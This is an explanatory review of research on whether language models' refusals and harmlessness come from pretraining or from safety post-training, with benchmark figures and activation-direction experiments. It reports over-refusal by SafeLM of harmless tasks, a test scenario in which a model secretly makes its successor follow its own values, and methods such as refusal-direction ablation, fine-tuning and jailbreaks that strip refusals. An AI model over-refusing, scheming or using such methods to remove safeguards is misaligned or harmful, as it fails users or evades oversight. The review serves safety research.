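# How much of a language model's harmlessness comes from pretraining and how much from safety post-training

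## Training stages and the parts of harmlessness

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They mostly decline to help with crimes, and they usually warn people who are about to do something dangerous. Developers call this behaviour harmlessness. Some of it probably comes from the long early part of training, when the model learns from text by people who expressed many opinions about theft, cruelty and poison. People usually credit harmlessness to the much shorter last part, in which developers teach the model how an assistant should reply.

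How much harmlessness comes from each stage matters in practice because anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) and train it further. Harmlessness learned late in training may be the easiest to remove this way.

### From predicting text to answering people

In pretraining, the first stage, an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters over a very large body of text so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Midtraining continues this process on a smaller amount of selected, higher-quality text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining and 100 billion in midtraining, then on another 50 or 100 billion to help them handle long documents. Research on this question often uses Olmo models because the Olmo team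 released its data and the intermediate versions of its models, which few developers do.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the story, Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job that he has been seeking for months. The model continues the story with David writing her a lukewarm reference, because a small betrayal is a likely continuation of such a story. An assistant instead responds to a request. In the same essay, a user asks for a one-stanza poem about turning language models into assistants, and the assistant replies with four rhyming lines on that subject. The mechanism has changed little, since the input is now a dialogue that stops where the assistant's turn begins, and the model continues it by writing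 that turn.

A base model can do this to some extent. Post-training, which is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, makes it reliable. Safety post-training is the part aimed at harmful requests and conduct.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example conversations and learns to imitate the assistant's side of them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used the Olmo 3 conversations for their own models. They count 2.15 million conversations, of which about 150,000, or roughly one in fourteen, concern safety.

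Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one marked better, and raises the probability of the better reply relative to the other. A model can learn things from this contrast that it can't learn from imitation. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model after SFT to imitate more replies from a strong model, its average score on ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead paired those replies with ones from a much weaker model and ran DPO, the average rose to 72.9. The benchmarks cover reasoning, knowledge, coding and instruction-following, so the result applies to harmlessness only by analogy.

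In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes answers, the answers are scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) contrasts an older form, in which a second neural network trained on human preferences gives the score, with a newer one, in which fixed rules compare the output with a reference answer. The RL stage of *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a recent open model, mostly uses the newer form, where a mathematical answer has to match the known one and code has to pass its tests. Olmo 3 combines rules for mathematics, code and precise instructions with a language model that judges general chat, but none of these four domains is safety.

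That may be part of why Olmo's safety score changes little after SFT. On Ettinger and colleagues' safety benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 92.1 after SFT, 88.9 after DPO and 89.5 at the end of training. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.5, 89.9 and 87.6 at the same stages. Ettinger and colleagues don't report this score for the base models, so how much SFT raised the score is unknown.

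The stages also overlap more than their names suggest. The Olmo team put instruction data and worked reasoning into midtraining to prepare for later stages, so its "base" model has already seen text resembling an assistant's responses. Within post-training, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, points out that the published recipe for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 runs SFT, RL, SFT, then RL, with each stage supplying material for the next.

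### Four things that pass for one

"Harmless" covers at least four properties, and there is no reason to expect them all to come from the same stage of training. Bank fraud can illustrate each one.

- **Recognising harm.** A user pastes in a text message that claims to come from their bank and asks for their PIN. The model identifies it as a scam.
- **Refusing.** A user asks the model to write such a message, and it declines.
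- **Preferring harmless actions when nobody asks.** A model running a small shop's customer service could hit its sales target by telling an elderly customer that their account is at risk. No one has told it to do this or forbidden it. It doesn't do it.
- **Lacking the knowledge.** A willing model has never read how card-skimming devices work, and its instructions for building one are useless.

A reply can condemn a harmful act while explaining how to do it, or approve of the act without giving any useful information. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), an industry-wide test of how well models resist hostile prompting, therefore has judges give each reply two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the act as acceptable and one for whether it gives information that makes the act easier.

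The third part is the hardest to measure, because asking a model about it ends up measuring something else. Jord Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, measures it indirectly. A user's message announces that a coin flip will decide whether the assistant gets a harmless task or a harmful one, and the text stops just before the result. A neutral predictor should give heads and tails equal odds. Base models come close to that at every size tested, with one mild exception, while most of the post-trained models lean towards whichever side brings the harmless task. The lean appears at the DPO stage in Olmo 3.1 Instruct but never appears in its sister model Olmo 3 Think, which goes through the same sequence of stages. Nguyen attributes the difference to the DPO data, since the Instruct pairs rank an assistant's replies in conversation, whereas the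 Think pairs rank the quality of reasoning. If that is right, the lean comes from the data used in DPO rather than from DPO itself. However, the test is far from a measure of conduct, because it only measures a lean in the prediction of one word, on combinations of only ten harmless and ten harmful tasks.

### What the numbers leave out

The *refusal rate* is the share of requests that a model declines. It has to be measured separately for harmful and harmless requests, because a model that declined everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives two examples of milder over-refusal from SafeLM, a model whose developers built safety into its pretraining. SafeLM declined to write about a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style, which it called inappropriate, and declined to design a diaper advertisement because it involved children's products. Neither rate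 measures the content of the replies. Some replies open with a refusal and then help anyway, and some comply too vaguely to be useful.

The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful prompts to which a model gives a harmful answer, so lower is safer. It is based on the content of the answers, so it depends on what counts as harmful, and Maple and colleagues note that the field has no standard definition. Some studies count any reply that isn't an explicit refusal, while others count only answers that would serve the prompt's purpose. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran one kind of attack on three models, 150 cases in all, and scored it both ways. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when scored by keyword matching, which only checks for stock phrases of refusal, and 2.7% of the time when scored by a judge that also rated how specific and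 convincing the answers were. They also read the final replies from one of the models and found that 31 of 50 merely restated the request.

So nonsense counts as a successful attack under the first method and as safety under the second. The second method is better, but it complicates comparisons that include weak models, because a model that answers every dangerous question with gibberish gets a perfect score. Maple and colleagues write that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe." An attack success rate therefore means little without some measure of capability.

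The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per attempt grows to about 60% over 90 attempts. When Nguyen, Menon and colleagues gave Llama 2, an older open-weight model, 50 plain requests once each, it gave no harmful answers. When they sampled 100 answers per request, the stricter judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates compare unlike things. This is a reason to trust differences within one study much more than differences between studies.

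The *misalignment rate* is the share of test scenarios in which a model chooses the action its developers would not want. Tice and colleagues use 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can make it faithful either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the model's own values. The researchers vary the wording and swap the order of the options so that a bias toward option "A" isn't mistaken for a moral preference. A model could still choose the approved answer on this test and act differently when it has real tools. Scores near 50% are also ambiguous, because a model that doesn't understand the questions will score about the same as one that understands them and is indifferent.

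### Three ways to test where it comes from

The simplest experiment is to compare a base model with its post-trained version, as Nguyen's coin flip does. The main weakness of this method is that the base model is seldom a clean baseline. Olmo's midtraining data is one reason, and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that the pretrained versions of Qwen, a Chinese family of open-weight models, already refuse some requests. Researchers who start from such a model will credit pretraining with habits that may have come from assistant-style text added late in that stage. The two versions often can't be given the same test, either, because the special formatting that marks turns in a chat has no defined meaning for a base model. Researchers therefore tend to give the base model the beginning of a harmful text and see whether it continues.

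A second approach tries to remove the safety training from the finished model, then measures how harmless the model still is. Researchers may fine-tune the model further or use refusal ablation, which removes a direction in the model's internal activations that separates harmful from harmless requests and influences whether it refuses. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) used several automated judges to count refusals of harmful and harmless prompts separately, before and after ablation. Removal disables one mechanism and may damage others, but it doesn't reverse the training, so refusals that survive might come from pretraining or from a part of post-training that the method missed.

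The third approach is the closest to a controlled experiment. Researchers pretrain several models on different text, give them all identical post-training, and measure the differences that remain. Tice and colleagues did this with four models. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) adds to this design by scoring each model right after pretraining, again after instruction tuning, and a third time after benign fine-tuning on mathematics problems.

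The main weakness here is that the models are small, because training takes so much compute. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a standard AI chip, for a model of 6.9 billion parameters. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took 1,024 of those chips about 56 days, or close to 1.4 million chip-hours, and researchers are unlikely to repeat that four times to vary one ingredient. Applying the small-scale findings to much larger models is therefore mostly extrapolation. Post-training can also affect the comparison even when it is held fixed. Tice and colleagues' added pretraining text was about AI systems that deceive or seek power, while their post-training safety data was mostly about users who want help with something harmful, so the two stages partly addressed different problems.

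### Why there is no single percentage

More of these experiments, or better measurement, won't let us divide harmlessness into shares such as 30% from pretraining and 70% from post-training.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, offer a precise definition of what a stage contributes. Take some measure of behaviour, γ. Score the finished model, then score the model that would have resulted if that stage's updates had never happened and all other stages had run as usual:

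effect of stage S = γ(model with S) − γ(model without S)

Now suppose that either pretraining on carefully chosen text or ordinary safety post-training alone would be enough to make a model decline to write the bank scam. Leaving out either one then has no effect, but leaving out both results in a model that writes the scam. Philosophers call these redundant causes, and the problem is an old one in medicine. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, show that when a patient has two sufficient causes of a disease, a study can underestimate the effect of either, and a true cause may appear to have no effect.

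The reverse case is at least as plausible for language models. Perhaps a refusal needs both a concept of fraud, which came from pretraining, and a habit of declining, which came from post-training. Then removing either one prevents the refusal, so each stage gets 100% of the credit and the shares add up to 200%. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) describes the same arithmetic in public health, where a heart attack can be fully attributable to high blood pressure and also to high cholesterol, and the fractions for separate causes usually add up to more than 100%.

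In both cases, the credit a stage receives depends on what is already in place. Safety post-training seems to do nothing if the model would have declined anyway, and everything if it wouldn't have. Tice and colleagues measured a version of this effect in their models. Zhang and colleagues' shortcut for estimating effects without retraining adds up the contributions of single training steps, so it would presumably miss this redundancy.

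Levine advises naming the intervention before asking for the fraction. For language models, that means specifying what "without safety post-training" involves. A developer could drop the 150,000 safety conversations from SFT and keep the other two million, or skip post-training altogether. Skipping it also removes most of the training in answering questions, and a model that rambles instead of answering will look safer on some of the measures above for reasons unrelated to harmlessness.

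## How base models respond to harmful requests

A base model has not been trained to decline requests, and researchers long assumed that it would continue whatever text it was given. Early results seemed to support this. Around 2020, researchers gave GPT-2 and similar models the beginning of a sentence and measured how toxic the continuation was. Some continuations contained insults and slurs even when the beginning was innocuous, because the models had learned from web pages that contain many of both.

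Those tests had no user whose requests a model could refuse. When researchers later formatted harmful requests as a conversation, base models refused a substantial share of them. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, to three base models: Qwen 1.5 with half a billion parameters, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion, and Meta's LLaMA 1 with 7 billion. They generated each reply by choosing the most likely token at every step, and counted it as a refusal if it started with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry".

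On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while their chat versions refused 90% and 3%. Chat training therefore nearly doubled the refusals of harmful requests, but the base models already refused fairly selectively.

### Two prompt formats, two answers

Earlier the same year, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues had written in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that "base models do not refuse harmful requests." Neel Nanda advised both projects, and the later paper reuses most of the earlier one's methods.

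However, the sentence in the earlier paper is based on reasoning, and Arditi and colleagues give no refusal count for base models. They reason that a base model given a question may well continue with another question, as an exam paper would. In their experiment on base models, they examined internal activations and supplied only the instruction followed by a line break. Nothing in such a text suggests that a reply comes next or who would write it.

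Kissane and colleagues marked the turns of the conversation and ended each prompt where the assistant's reply should begin. The Qwen base model worked with its chat version's special formatting, but Gemma 2 mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense until they changed the labels slightly. For LLaMA 1, they used plain labels for the user and the assistant. The same model can therefore write refusals when the prompt is set up for an assistant's reply and more questions when it isn't. Kissane and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact rates, since small edits to the prompt can change a base model's output a lot.

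Phrase matching can miscount refusals. Kissane and colleagues expected it to miss more refusals from base models, which may decline in unusual words. Arditi and colleagues show how it can also count a harmful reply as a refusal. Their example comes from a chat model with its refusal direction removed, whose reply opens with the usual disclaimer and then outlines how to break into a laboratory. The 52% of base model replies that were not counted as refusals were also not necessarily harmful.

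### Chatbot text in the training data

Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people have posted many of its replies online. Base model training data that includes later web pages therefore probably contains refusals by an assistant that had already been through safety post-training. If base models learned to refuse from those pages, the behavior originally came from another model's post-training.

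A base model can learn to refuse harmful requests without training on ChatGPT's output. LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests it was given, although all of its web pages date from before November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. The rest of its training text, such as books and code, makes up less than a tenth of the mixture and is unlikely to contain ChatGPT-style refusals.

Many refusals from the base models Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 read like a chat model's, whereas LLaMA 1 often wrote short, blunt statements. Vicuna, the chat version of LLaMA 1, gave long moralising explanations. Chatbot transcripts copied into the pretraining data would explain why the newer base models sound like chatbots. But LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, and Kissane and colleagues say that this alone might account for the difference.

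Another comparison gives weak evidence against the contamination theory. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two base models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Llama 2, whose training text ends in September 2022, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, while Gemma 7B, whose text runs into 2023, did so for 85.4%. The chat versions did so for 0% and 2.1%, respectively. If chatbot transcripts were the main source of a base model's caution, one would expect Gemma to be more cautious. The evidence is weak because the models come from different companies and differ in many other ways.

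In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) collected 1,800 documents from Olmo 3's public pretraining and midtraining data in which a paragraph opens with a phrase like "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". When they asked the 7-billion-parameter base model how to commit a massacre, it refused in all eight samples. One reply began "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", a sentence the model is unlikely to have learned from people talking to each other.

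The presence of such documents doesn't prove that they cause the refusals. Testing that would require removing them and retraining the model. Wang and colleagues did something similar for mathematical reasoning. They took a word that opens most of the worked-reasoning examples in Olmo's midtraining data, replaced it with "chicken", and retrained from an earlier version of the model. Accuracy on 500 maths problems, with "chicken" supplied as the start of the reply, rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. So a model can learn a whole way of responding from the words that tend to open a particular kind of document. The original word still had its effect after it was removed from midtraining, probably because the model had already learned the association in pretraining. Wang and colleagues didn't run this experiment on refusals, but if refusals work the same way, removing the documents from midtraining alone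 wouldn't get rid of them.

Filtering can also make modern training text unusual, as chatbot transcripts do. After Kissane and colleagues published their results, Lawrence Chan commented that Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 had not necessarily learned from ordinary web text. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe material. This could raise the refusal rate indirectly, because if a filter deletes pages where somebody answers a dangerous question, pages where somebody declines make up more of what is left. But this kind of filtering evidently doesn't guarantee a cautious base model. Google used the same techniques for the first Gemma, according to its report on Gemma 2, and that earlier model gave harmful answers to 85.4% of Qi and colleagues' requests.

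The case for instruction data is stronger. Qwen 2's developers mixed examples of instructions and responses into pretraining, as they say they had done for earlier versions, and used earlier Qwen models to write some of the training text. That earlier practice would explain why the Qwen 1.5 base model had no trouble with chat formatting. Olmo's midtraining also includes instruction data, so researchers could run the same harmful requests on its versions from before and after midtraining to measure how much of the refusal rate arises during that stage. Wang and colleagues tested the safety of only the finished base model.

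### The word "Assistant"

A base model may also refuse because it is predicting what a certain kind of speaker would write. Assistants in novels, office emails and customer-service logs are mostly polite and law-abiding, so a refusal is a plausible next line when someone asks one of them to forge a signature.

An informal check in the discussion under *Base LLMs Refuse Too* tested Pythia 12B, an older base model trained on the Pile, a public dataset from 2020, so ChatGPT can't have influenced it. The model refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had plain labels for the user and the assistant, and 100% when it had a short introduction describing the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite. The introduction came from Vicuna's standard setup and doesn't mention refusing or danger. Kissane and colleagues had left it out when they tested LLaMA 1 because they didn't want the prompt itself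 to cause the refusals.

The jump in refusals from 13% to 100% shows how strongly the description of the speaker can affect the reply. But the check includes no figure for harmless requests, so it doesn't show that the described assistant refused because the requests were harmful. A model that answered everything with an apology would also have scored 100%. Many of Pythia's refusals claimed ignorance or inability without objecting to the request, and without the introduction it often wrote nonsense.

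A cleaner test would change only the label. One commenter predicted that a base model would portray a "henchman" as much less scrupulous than an "assistant". That seems likely and would be easy to check, but Kissane and colleagues didn't vary the label this way.

### Refusing for lack of an answer

Kissane and colleagues call a reply an "incompetent refusal" when the model declines a request by claiming that it doesn't understand or can't do it. They saw this often in LLaMA 1 when they strengthened the base model's own refusal direction. People often write similar replies online. For example, someone asks how to get past the lock on a phone, and someone else answers, "Sorry, I have no idea." The answer expresses no disapproval, but a program that counts refusal phrases may record it as a refusal.

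The 3% rate for harmless requests suggests that incompetence doesn't explain the whole 48%, since a model that was merely confused should apologise about as often when someone asks for a recipe. However, harmful requests tend to be about things most people can't do, such as writing malware, so honest admissions of ignorance would also be more common for them.

XSTest is a test set of 250 safe prompts that use the vocabulary of dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 unsafe prompts. Wang and colleagues sampled eight replies to each prompt from the Olmo 3 base model and used a separate model, WildGuard, to judge them. Olmo refused 56.3% of the unsafe prompts and 5.5% of the safe ones. Alarming words or general confusion would not produce a difference that large.

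In some cases, a model's apparent refusals come almost entirely from incompetence. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in Hausa, a West African language. They call it their base model, although it has had instruction training. It refused all 500 harmful prompts, but a Gemini model acting as judge rated 96.2% of the refusals as low quality and only 0.4% as high quality. When Lemofouet and colleagues read the replies themselves, they found that the model often hadn't engaged with the prompt at all. Its helpfulness score on 200 harmless prompts was 25.6%.

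The judge could label replies to harmful prompts only as safe or unsafe, so it labeled garbled Hausa safe, which counted as a refusal. Lemofouet and colleagues then trained four more versions of the model on Hausa safety examples. In the most fluent version, the share of replies to harmful prompts that were of medium or high quality reached 45%. The refusal rate was 100% before and after this training in every version, so it did not reflect the change in quality.

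The same thing could happen in English with a weak enough base model. A low refusal rate on harmless requests doesn't fully rule it out, because counting refusal phrases doesn't detect gibberish answers. A better check is whether the model gives useful answers to harmless requests of similar difficulty, which Kissane and colleagues don't report.

### Newer models and how a reply opens

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals and harmful answers separately on 159 requests from HarmBench, another public test set. It tested two base models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Both came out after ChatGPT, and their developers haven't published the training data. The table compares these results with the others. A dash means the study gives no figure.

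| Base model | Source | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, Gemma 2 and LLaMA 1 (average) | Kissane and colleagues | 48% | 3% | – |
| Pythia 12B | comment on *Base LLMs Refuse Too* | 13% | – | – |
| Llama 2 7B | Qi and colleagues | – | – | 68.6% |
| Gemma 7B | Qi and colleagues | – | – | 85.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Yu and colleagues | 55.3% | 0.8% | 48.4% |
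| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yu and colleagues | 61.0% | 5.2% | 32.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Wang and colleagues | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |

The refusal and harmful-reply rates for Llama 3 add up to more than 100%. Of 159 replies, 88 counted as refusals and 77 as harmful, so at least six counted as both. Yu and colleagues look for a refusal only in the first 150 characters, so a reply that apologizes and then helps can count as both. At least ten of Qwen 2.5's replies counted as neither.

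This table can't be used to rank the models, because a model's score can depend heavily on the test. With the same judge, Qwen 2.5 gave harmful answers to 7.5% of the requests in one of Yu and colleagues' test sets and to 61.5% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. A base model used as the baseline in *Beyond Safe Data* scored 9.89% on a third test, in which the model completes a given text.

Such studies also select for base models that already behave somewhat like assistants, and these probably refuse more than base models in general. Yu and colleagues, for example, wanted a third base model, from the Mistral family, but used its instruction-tuned version because the base model didn't reliably follow the format.

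Even for one model and one set of requests, the rate depends on how the reply happens to begin. The probability of a whole reply is a product of two parts:

P(reply | request) = P(opening | request) × P(rest of the reply | request, opening)

Wang and colleagues studied the opening of a reply separately from its continuation by supplying the first few tokens themselves and letting Olmo write the rest. They compared two openings that differ only in spacing and punctuation. With one, Olmo gave harmful answers to 0.2% of the unsafe prompts and refused 81.9%. With the other, it gave harmful answers to 42.4% and refused 38.3%. Olmo's harmful-answer rate without a supplied opening is 27.3%, so this trivial change could move the rate well below or above its usual level.

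This difference again seems to come from the training text. After the safer opening, Olmo's internal activations resemble those for the worked-reasoning examples in its midtraining data, and the model tends to reason about the request before answering, often noting that it is illegal and then declining. After the other opening, the resemblance soon fades, and the replies are much shorter and more often go straight to an answer. This evidence is correlational, unlike the "chicken" experiment. In two Qwen 3 base models, the safer opening instead lowered refusals of unsafe prompts, so the effect depends on a particular model's training data.

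WildGuard's harm label includes replies that only begin to comply or that repeat the request, so the 42.4% may overstate how much usable help the model gave. The broad label can't explain the gap between the openings, because WildGuard graded both.

Starting the response with an apology has a similar effect. Qi and colleagues note that text opening with a refusal rarely goes on to provide what was refused, and a model can learn this pattern in pretraining. In Wang and colleagues' test, an apologetic opening made Olmo refuse 99.4% of the unsafe prompts but also 89.1% of the safe ones. The model seems to separate requests it should refuse from those it should answer largely through its choice of opening, which a supplied apology bypasses.

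### Refusals and human norms

If a base model trained without chatbot text refuses half of all harmful requests and answers harmless ones sensibly, it has learned that people in an assistant's position turn down certain requests, and roughly which ones. A model can learn this norm without adopting it as its own. The same training also teaches it how people who ignore the norm talk, which is why GPT-2 could write slurs. Whether a reply follows the norm depends on who seems to be speaking and how the reply has begun.

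A model can know the norm in this sense without preferring to follow it. Base models showed almost no preference for harmless tasks in Nguyen's coin-flip test, so a habit of writing refusals apparently doesn't come with a preference for following the norm.

Nobody has yet satisfactorily measured refusals in a competent base model whose training text contains no output from safety-trained models. LLaMA 1 and Pythia come closest, with refusal rates of about half and 13%, but both are weak models, and many of their refusals are admissions of incompetence. The newer models are competent enough to make the XSTest comparison meaningful, but their training text probably includes output from other companies' safety-trained models. When Olmo refuses in the voice of a customer-friendly chatbot, it may be repeating a developer's 2022 decision about what a chatbot should refuse, rather than reflecting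 what people in general believe about massacres. Both probably contribute, and the refusal rate can't separate their effects.

A refusal rate of zero would be just as hard to interpret. Arditi and colleagues gave base models bare instructions, with no assistant's turn in which to refuse. The models' internal activations still differed between harmful and harmless instructions, in much the same way as in the chat versions.

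## How base models represent harm and refusal

Each layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token in a request. These numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space, where a concept such as harm often corresponds to a direction. Points further along that direction come from text in which the concept is more present.

To find such a direction, Arditi and colleagues ran each chat model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At a given layer and token position, they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

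r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

Suppose that activations consisted of only two numbers, and that four requests produced these points:

| Request | Activation | Activation with r removed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, about computers | (4, 5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Harmful, about chemistry | (6, 3) | (1.5, −1.5) |
| Harmless, about computers | (1, 2) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
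| Harmless, about chemistry | (3, 0) | (1.5, −1.5) |

The harmful requests average (5, 4) and the harmless ones (2, 1), so the difference is r = (3, 3). The subject cancels out because both groups cover the same subjects. Adding r to the harmless computer request moves it to (4, 5), the position of the harmful computer request. Removing each point's component along r makes harmful and harmless requests about the same subject coincide, while requests about computers stay far from those about chemistry.

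Researchers can also test whether a network uses a direction by adding and removing it. When Arditi and colleagues added r to the activations of Gemma 7B's chat version, the model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. Removing r made chat models refuse far less. They therefore call r the refusal direction, but acknowledge it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

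### The chat model's direction in base models

In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from each of four chat models and compared it with the activations of the corresponding base model. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was high on harmful instructions and low on harmless ones, much as it was in the chat models. Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction already exists after pretraining and that safety training repurposes it for refusal.

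The two groups of instructions differ in more than harm. The harmful ones come from test sets built to provoke refusals, and the harmless ones come from Alpaca, a general collection of everyday tasks. The subjects matched in the toy example, but here r may include some difference in topic or phrasing, which a base model would also represent.

This test only reads activations, but the researchers who counted refusals in the base versions of Qwen 1.5, Gemma 2 and LLaMA 1 also changed those models' activations. Using 32 pairs of instructions, they extracted one direction from each base model and another from its chat version, then applied each to the base model. In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, adding either direction raised the refusal rate for harmful requests above 88% but also made the models refuse harmless requests. Removing either direction nearly eliminated their refusals.

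In LLaMA 1, adding the direction still produced refusals, but removing it didn't stop the base model from refusing. Its chat version, Vicuna, stopped refusing when the researchers removed Vicuna's own direction, but not when they removed the direction found in the base model. Chat training seems to have changed the refusal mechanism more in this family than in the other two. Chatbot text in the newer models' pretraining data could explain the difference, as could LLaMA 1's weaker capabilities.

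Removing a direction is a harder test to pass than adding one. Researchers can choose how strongly to add a direction, so one that only partly matches the one the network uses may still cause refusals if they add enough of it. But if removing a direction stops the refusals, the network must have depended on it.

A more recent paper, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), seems to contradict the idea of repurposing. It found a cosine similarity of only 0.155 between the refusal directions extracted from the Olmo 3 base model and its chat version. Unrelated directions would rarely exceed 0.07, so the base model has a weak precursor of the chat model's refusal direction. Over 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, the base model's direction settled into its final form without getting any closer to the chat model's. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training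 mostly builds the refusal mechanism anew.

Both findings can be partly right, because they measure different things. Arditi and colleagues' test depends on how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie along the chat direction. In a base model, that distance is

gap along the chat direction = total gap × cosine similarity of the two directions

With a similarity of 0.155, the chat direction would still capture about 15% of the gap. That might be enough to tell the groups apart, even though most of the difference is in other directions. This overlap probably doesn't explain why the base and chat models in the appendix looked so alike, so the model families may really differ. Instruction data in pretraining can't fully explain that difference, since Olmo's midtraining includes it too.

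*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) also found that removing the refusal direction from an OLMo base model made almost no difference, while the model had a working one after SFT. But the base model refused few of the 60 test prompts to begin with, so removing the direction could not have changed much.

### Recognising harm without refusing

These experiments address whether a network represents a request as harmful and, separately, whether it uses that representation to refuse. Representing harm helps a base model predict text even if it never refuses anything. For example, a forum thread about poisoning rats continues differently from one about poisoning a husband, so a model that doesn't distinguish them will predict both badly.

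In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether chat models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Their test included harmful requests that the models accepted and harmless ones that the models refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that precedes the reply, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. Accepted harmful requests therefore clustered with other harmful requests at the first position and with other accepted requests at the second.

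Zhao and colleagues then added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". The two directions clearly have different effects. But the refusal direction might still change the model's assessment of harm without changing its answer, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal.

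The harmfulness result has only partly been replicated in other models. Reblitz-Richardson found that adding a harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's judgements. A similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B disappeared in a stricter test that used a random direction of the same strength as a control.

Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) suppressed the refusal signal in the models Zhao and colleagues studied but left the harmfulness signal high. To address this, *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together.

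Zhao and colleagues studied no base models, so their results don't show which training stage produces the harmfulness signal. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) attributes it to pretraining. It proposes that the early layers separate malicious from ordinary inputs using ethical concepts learned from text, and that alignment training teaches the middle layers to turn that difference into the first words of a refusal or an acceptance. The base model experiments broadly fit this account. Base models do seem to represent harm, but whether they already use that representation to refuse varies by family. The best evidence that some do comes from Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5.

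### Moral directions

A model might also refuse because it represents an act as wrong, a broader category than harmful. Reblitz-Richardson looked for moral content in Olmo 3 by subtracting average activations on neutral text from those on moral text, using three datasets that include fables and short moral stories. The three resulting directions span a small moral subspace of the model's activation space. Its similarity to its final form was 0.869 after 1,000 training steps and 0.999 by the end of pretraining. SFT rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, and later stages of post-training did not rotate it further.

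Post-training preserves the moral subspace far better than it preserves the base model's refusal direction. But telling moral text from neutral text may be too easy a test. A simple classifier separated the two perfectly at every checkpoint, including the earliest. A model could pass by representing only that a passage is about lying or loyalty, and not which side is in the wrong.

Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether the chat version of Olmo 3 uses this subspace when it refuses, by copying activations between 42 pairs of closely matched requests and measuring how much the model's internal signals for moral judgement and refusal shifted. Copying only the part along 16 moral directions produced 66% of the full effect on judgement but 24% of the full effect on refusal. Using more than the first three directions did not increase the effect on refusal. Olmo's refusals thus seem to depend on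 a narrow signal of harm, with little influence from most of what the model represents about right and wrong.

The sample is small, and a confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal includes zero. Llama 3.1 gave a different result, with 79% of the effect for judgement and 85% for refusal. Its refusals apparently do depend on broad moral content, so it is too early to generalize about what refusal depends on.

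### Helpful characters and evil ones

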